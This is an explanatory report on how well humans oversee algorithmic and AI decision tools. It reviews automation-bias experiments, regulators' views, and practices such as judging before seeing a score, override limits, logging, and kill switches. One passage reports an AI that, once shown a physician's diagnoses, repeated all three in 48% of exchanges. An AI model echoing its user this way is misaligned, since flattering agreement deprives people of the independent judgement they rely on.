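Green finds a weakness in each kind of policy. An organisation can get around a ban on fully automated decisions by having someone approve every output. Giving people discretion often makes decisions worse, because they tend to reject good advice and accept bad advice. Under policies that require "meaningful" involvement, reviewers are supposed to understand how a tool works, weigh all the relevant information and have the authority to override the tool. But according to Green, many reviewers already have that authority and use it badly, and explaining a tool's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong.

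Advice can strongly influence even experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The researchers simulated the AI, so these figures don't measure how often radiologists follow a real product's errors.

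Green also objects that human oversight makes faulty tools easier to defend. An agency can promote a tool as more objective than its staff, then answer critics by saying that staff check it. Austria's employment service praised the precision of its algorithm for sorting jobseekers, but called it only a "second opinion" when the public objected. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers who used it, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they had chosen to put it into use.

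The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) has a similar concern. Its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) borrows Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who absorbs the blame for a system's failure, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The briefing lists 12 mistaken assumptions about oversight. They include the beliefs that:

- a system will hand unusual cases over to a person
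- automation doesn't influence human judgement
- people and machines decide better together
- operators have the authority to decide
- operators know what to do and are able to do it

NaviHealth's case managers lacked that authority in practice, and screeners in Allegheny County apparently never identified the fault in their scores.

Financial regulators also consider a "human in the loop", a person who checks or approves individual outputs, an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026). The article, which covers the views of executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, reports that regulators want firms to make someone responsible for the whole process in which they use the technology.

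At three roundtables the Bank of England (2026) held in late 2025, several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what AI systems can do. Firms also have a financial reason to prefer these controls, since human reviewers are expensive. The doubts about human review mainly concern generative and agentic AI, which can produce more than anyone could read. A person can more easily examine a single credit or bail score.

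According to Physicians Practice (2026), an essay published in JAMA in August 2026 argues that where AI alone consistently does better than doctors alone, people who correct the AI will probably make the results worse. The bail study in which 90% of judges did worse than the tool fits this argument. But the argument applies only where the AI is better at the whole decision, including any goals that its accuracy score leaves out.

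### The reply to Green

People sometimes check algorithms well. Green acknowledges that staff in Allegheny County overrode many of the tool's errors, and says it is still unclear how much better design and training could improve oversight. Grimon and Mills's later trial in a Colorado county also suggests that staff can use a score well. In both counties, staff had details of the new allegation that the model lacked. The evidence against human oversight is therefore weaker where reviewers have their own information than where they have little beyond what the tool uses.

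Green also argues that even perfect checking can't justify some tools. Even if a reviewer caught every false match from a facial recognition system, people could still object that police shouldn't be watching the neighbourhood at all. Better oversight could even make such a system harder to oppose.

Demands for human oversight can be confused. Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use a risk tool in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion, and it upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that a tool can't improve decisions if it never changes them.

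### Justifying the tool before use

Green would require an agency to justify a tool before staff see it. The agency first checks whether society should ban the use outright. It then asks how much individual discretion the decision needs, and how trustworthy the tool is given the harm a mistake would do. If the decision needs little discretion and the tool is trustworthy, the tool can decide mostly alone. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the tool is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. In all other cases, people decide by default, and the agency adds the tool only if tests show that it improves their decisions.

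Those tests would start in a laboratory with members of the public, who are cheap to recruit, and continue with the staff who would use the tool. The agency would keep monitoring after launch. It would also publish its case and seek approval from the public or an elected body. Green models this requirement on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

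A private company can test a tool before adopting it, even without oversight from a city council. In a June 2026 consultation report, the FSB describes a large international bank that compared a new machine-learning model for its trading business with its existing model. The new model didn't consistently perform better, and its training data didn't represent the data it would meet in use. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one. Green would also ask the bank to test how well its staff worked with the new model.

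This standard is demanding. An agency that needed proof that its human checks work would find few good tests of the most common practices.

### Judging before seeing the score

A reviewer who sees a score first may look for reasons to agree with it. Some organisations therefore ask reviewers to record their own answer, then show them the score and let them revise. Green mentions experiments in which this helped. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* also reports that people, even physicians, deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it first.

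The most direct test of whether the practice helps people catch a failing tool had a discouraging result. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 participants to listen to 40 recorded heartbeats and classify each as normal or abnormal. They told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier testing. It was actually correct on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In those last ten, the picture of the sound wave also came from a different recording, giving participants another sign that something was wrong.

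Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half gave their own answer first and could then change it.

Average accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Judging first didn't help overall, and in the last block those who had judged first did worse, with 52% correct against 65% for the other group. The AI was always wrong in that block and there were only two possible answers, so those who had judged first ended up agreeing with the AI's wrong answer 48% of the time.

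Participants seem to have doubted themselves more than the AI. In the group that judged first, people's unaided answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, but they became less confident in them. After the experiment, only six of the 48 reported noticing that the AI had become less reliable, and the number rose to 18 when the researchers asked directly about changes.

The trial has clear limits. Eighteen of the participants were final-year medical students, though the researchers found that experience made no difference. Participants had only a short description of each patient, with no examination or further notes. The AI also declined steadily, whereas a real fault might come and go. Still, the experiment gives hospitals little support for relying on judging first to catch a failing tool.

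Another trial also found no clear advantage in having people give their own opinion before seeing the AI's. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (Bihorac, 2026) describes the trial, in which researchers at Stanford and Microsoft tested 70 US physicians on written cases. Those who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85% for their reasoning, and those who gave their own first averaged 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

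That trial did reveal a separate problem. When the AI had seen a physician's three suggested diagnoses, its answer included all three in 48% of the exchanges examined, compared with only 3% when the AI answered first. A physician who wants an independent second opinion should therefore keep their own diagnoses hidden from the AI.

Making a judgement before seeing the tool's score may help the organisation more than the individual reviewer, because it leaves a record of what people thought without the tool.

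| AI's accuracy | Share of recordings on which the doctor's first answer matches the AI's |
|---|---|
| 90% | 74% |
| 60% | 56% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 0% | 20% |

With 200 recordings a week, chance alone would seldom move the matching rate by more than about six percentage points, so a fall from 74% to 56% would stand out even if no single doctor had noticed anything. Final answers are a less reliable measure because many doctors change theirs to match the AI.

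Judging a case before seeing the score takes extra time on every case. It can also make people too quick to dismiss the score, as may have happened in Douglas County. Researchers have tested the practice in the laboratory, with mixed results.

### Showing uncertainty

A single score can look more precise than it is. Suppose a lender approves applicants who score 600 or more, and two equally accurate models give the same person 610 and 570. The scores alone don't show whether to approve that person. A loan officer who sees both knows to give more weight to the applicant's income and explanation. The lender could also show a range, or mark scores too close to the threshold to be decisive.

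The admissions experiment by Lee and colleagues comes closest to a field test. It suggests that experienced staff can prevent an arbitrary choice between two models from deciding an applicant's outcome. But each officer saw only one score, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when staff learn that the models disagree.

The university's two models disagreed so often that, if it had flagged every difference in score band, officers would have seen warnings on most applications and might soon have ignored them. An organisation would do better to flag only the disagreements that could change its recommendation.

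More information doesn't necessarily help people catch errors. Bihorac describes a 2023 study led by Sarah Jabbour, in which 457 American clinicians assessed cases of acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to reverse the fall. Schlicker and colleagues recommend uncertainty indicators but didn't test them. Jabbour's result is only a caution about that recommendation, because the explanations in her study didn't estimate uncertainty.

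A model can also show little uncertainty when its score is wrong. When Allegheny County's database queries returned false zeros, nothing in the model's input showed that a family's history was missing, so a range around the score could have been narrow and still missed the correct value. Two models that predict the same poor proxy can agree perfectly, so their agreement doesn't show that either is right. The case for showing uncertainty so far rests on reasoning alone, because the field experiment tested something else.

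### Limiting the number of overrides

If workers often override recommendations, people in similar situations may get different results depending on who handles their case. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel and colleagues treat overrides as a limited resource. A worker who has only a few overrides has a reason to save them for the cases where they would do the most good.

When overrides are limited, a simple calculation shows when a caseworker should use them. Suppose a caseworker has one override left and four cases to come. The benefit of overriding is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 in each case, and the caseworker learns it only when the case arrives. In the last case, any benefit is worth taking, so an override saved for that case yields 50 on average. In the third case, the caseworker should therefore override only if the benefit is above 50. The same reasoning gives a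 threshold for the second case and then for the first.

| Case | Override if the benefit is above |
|---|---|
| First | 69.5 |
| Second | 62.5 |
| Third | 50 |
| Fourth | 0 |

Following these thresholds gives an average benefit of 74, compared with 50 for always using the override on the first case. A good caseworker will therefore be choosier early in the period than towards the end. A burst of overrides in the last week of the month doesn't necessarily mean that staff have become careless.

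In the same calculation, a family for whom an override would bring a benefit of 65 gets help if its case comes second but not if it comes first. The organisation has removed inconsistency between workers but introduced a new unfairness, because whether a family gets help now depends on when its case comes up.

A limit on overrides does the most damage when a tool breaks. Suppose a loan desk receives 10,000 scores a year and may override 200 of them. In a normal year staff notice 150 wrong scores, so the limit does no harm. If a database fault raises that to 600, staff must follow 400 scores that they know are wrong. NaviHealth's length-of-stay target put similar pressure on case managers, who could ask for more days in some cases but not in many.

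A firm that forbids its staff to disagree with a tool more than 2% of the time also faces a legal difficulty, because it would find it hard to argue that they exercise judgement. Green notes that guidance from European and UK data protection authorities treats constant agreement with a tool as a sign that nobody is really making the decision.

A softer limit avoids most of these problems. Staff could keep overriding scores after reaching it, but someone would then examine both the worker's decisions and the tool. The field records in *Budgeting Discretion* don't show that a limit improves decisions, so the case for one rests on reasoning alone.

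### Logging overrides and feeding them back

The FSB recommends that financial firms track when staff override AI recommendations, look for patterns and use them to improve both the AI and how people oversee it. It wants firms to investigate both staff who approve everything and overrides so widespread that they may indicate the tool has the wrong objective. It suggests rewarding staff for the quality of their oversight decisions.

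The reasons matter more than the total. Suppose a child-welfare agency logs 300 overrides in a year:

- In 120, the screener relied on something in the new allegation that the tool couldn't know. These need no repair, because supplying such information is the screener's job.
- In 100, the screener found a wrong or outdated record. Someone should check whether the same error affects other families.
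- In 80, the screener thought the family was already getting enough help. Managers have to decide whether that is a good reason not to investigate, and write it into the policy if it is.

If developers treat every override as the correct answer and retrain the tool to match, it will learn the staff's mistakes. A tool that copied the weaker bail judges, for example, would rate every defendant without a telephone number as a higher risk. Developers should instead learn from what happened after a decision, wherever they can observe it. This requires the same records as measuring the quality of overrides.

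Logging can also discourage disagreement if staff must give reasons only when they override the score. An organisation can instead ask for one sentence of explanation for every decision, or require reasons for all overrides and a random sample of agreements.

Green includes written justification and a supervisor's approval among the practices researchers should evaluate. Allegheny County has an approval rule for high-risk cases, but the studies of its tool don't separate the effect of that rule from the effect of the score. The case for logging therefore rests on reasoning alone, although nobody can test the other practices without a log.

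### Layers of oversight and the power to stop

One reviewer can't catch every kind of failure. The FSB describes several forms of human oversight that a firm can combine, including approval of each decision, senior control over how much freedom an AI system has, a "kill switch" that lets people halt or restrict the system, and a way for customers to appeal.

| Who | What they could catch | What they would probably miss |
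|---|---|---|
| Loan officer reading an application | A wrong record about one applicant | A slow decline across thousands of cases |
| Monitoring team that didn't build the model | The decline, from figures for the whole desk | A fact known only to the applicant |
| Senior manager responsible for lending | A threshold or goal that no longer suits the business | Mistakes in individual files |
| Applicant who appeals | An error about their own life | Errors affecting people who never appeal |

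The FSB wants people who had no part in designing or developing a tool to monitor it after launch. In the heart-sound trial, most participants failed to notice when the tool's performance collapsed, which suggests why this matters. Schlicker and colleagues, who ran the trial, argue that hospitals and developers may be better placed to notice than a doctor under time pressure, because they can track results across many patients. The trial supports the need for a separate monitoring team, but it didn't include one, so it doesn't show whether one would work.

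Someone also needs the authority to stop the tool without first persuading the people who profit from it. At U.S. Bank, testing below the alert threshold revealed the problem, but the bank ended the tests and kept the limits on alerts.

Stopping a tool can also cause harm. The February minutes in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that some members, who come mostly from financial and technology firms, questioned whether a kill switch might shut down a system and hold up payments across the financial system. The FSB's description allows for gradual steps. A lender could first send every low-scoring application to a person, then stop using the score for refusals, and only then switch the model off. It must also keep enough staff who can assess applications without a score, or it won't realistically be able to switch the model off.

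Some systems act too quickly for anyone to intervene. The same minutes record a discussion of how AI agents might outpace the usual ways of escalating a problem. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FSB wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval, which would let people decide in advance where it stops. According to the Bank of England, members at the consortium's June meeting said that a human in the loop may not be practical everywhere and suggested rehearsing failures through simulation exercises.

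More layers of oversight can also leave nobody feeling responsible. TD Bank's compliance officer, for example, assumed that other executives were getting the same reports. Each layer therefore needs a named person and a stated task. The case for combining layers rests only on reasoning.

### Time, staff and freedom to disagree

The other practices all depend on working conditions. The EDPS calls for stable and fair conditions, enough time for each review, and training and support for operators. It also warns organisations not to use operators as scapegoats when a system fails.

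To protect review time, an organisation first needs to calculate how many cases each reviewer can handle. If a proper review takes 15 minutes and a reviewer has six hours a day for reviews, that reviewer can handle 24 cases a day. Sending 40 leaves nine minutes for each. The organisation then has to hire more people, let cases wait or raise the score threshold for review, and a manager should choose openly among these options. Otherwise, reviewers will cope by reading less of each file.

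Staff need more than an override button to be free to disagree with the tool. An organisation shouldn't do what naviHealth did and judge staff by how closely they match the tool. It can also share responsibility for a departure, as Maryland does when an agency head signs for a security risk that the agency can't remove in time.

However, an employer can't remove every penalty for disagreeing with an algorithm. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research finding that doctors who disagree with AI may be at greater risk of losing a malpractice suit. If so, a doctor may follow a recommendation for legal protection even when the hospital encourages independent judgement. Albright suggests that recommendations similarly protected Kentucky's bail judges from blame.

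Training helps less than many organisations hope. Bihorac describes a trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan, in which 44 physicians took a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its answers, and then worked through six written cases. Physicians whose AI gave only accurate suggestions averaged 84.9% for their reasoning, while those who received errors in three of the six cases averaged 73.3%. Everyone had taken the course, so the trial can't show how much it helped, but it didn't fully protect them from the AI's errors. Green cites research showing that training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

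The evidence for protecting reviewers' time and their freedom to disagree comes mainly from organisations that failed to do so. U.S. Bank's overstretched investigators and naviHealth's targets show how judgement could plausibly fail, but neither case includes a comparison with similar staff working under better conditions. This practice, too, rests on reasoning rather than a direct test, though it has more support from real workplaces than a limit on overrides does.

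### Evidence and cost

An organisation with little money could start by logging reasons and recording first judgements on a random sample of cases. Both are fairly cheap and would help it find out whether its more expensive checks are working.

| Practice | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the score | Reviewers adopt the tool's answer without forming their own | Tested in the laboratory, with mixed results and no benefit when the tool was failing | Extra time on every case |
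| Showing uncertainty | Staff treat a borderline score as decisive | Reasoned only; a field experiment tested a related question | Too many warnings, which staff may ignore |
| Limiting overrides | Similar cases get different results from different workers | Reasoned only, from a mathematical model | Known errors stand once the limit runs out |
| Logging overrides and feeding them back | The organisation repeats errors that its staff have already noticed | Reasoned only | Writing and analysis time, and less disagreement if only overrides need reasons |
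| Layers of oversight and the power to stop | Reviewers miss faults that appear only across many cases | Reasoned only | Extra staff, unclear responsibility and disruption when the tool stops |
| Protecting time, staffing and freedom to disagree | Staff see a problem but can't afford to act on it | Reasoned only, with supporting cases from real workplaces | Higher staffing costs or fewer cases reviewed |
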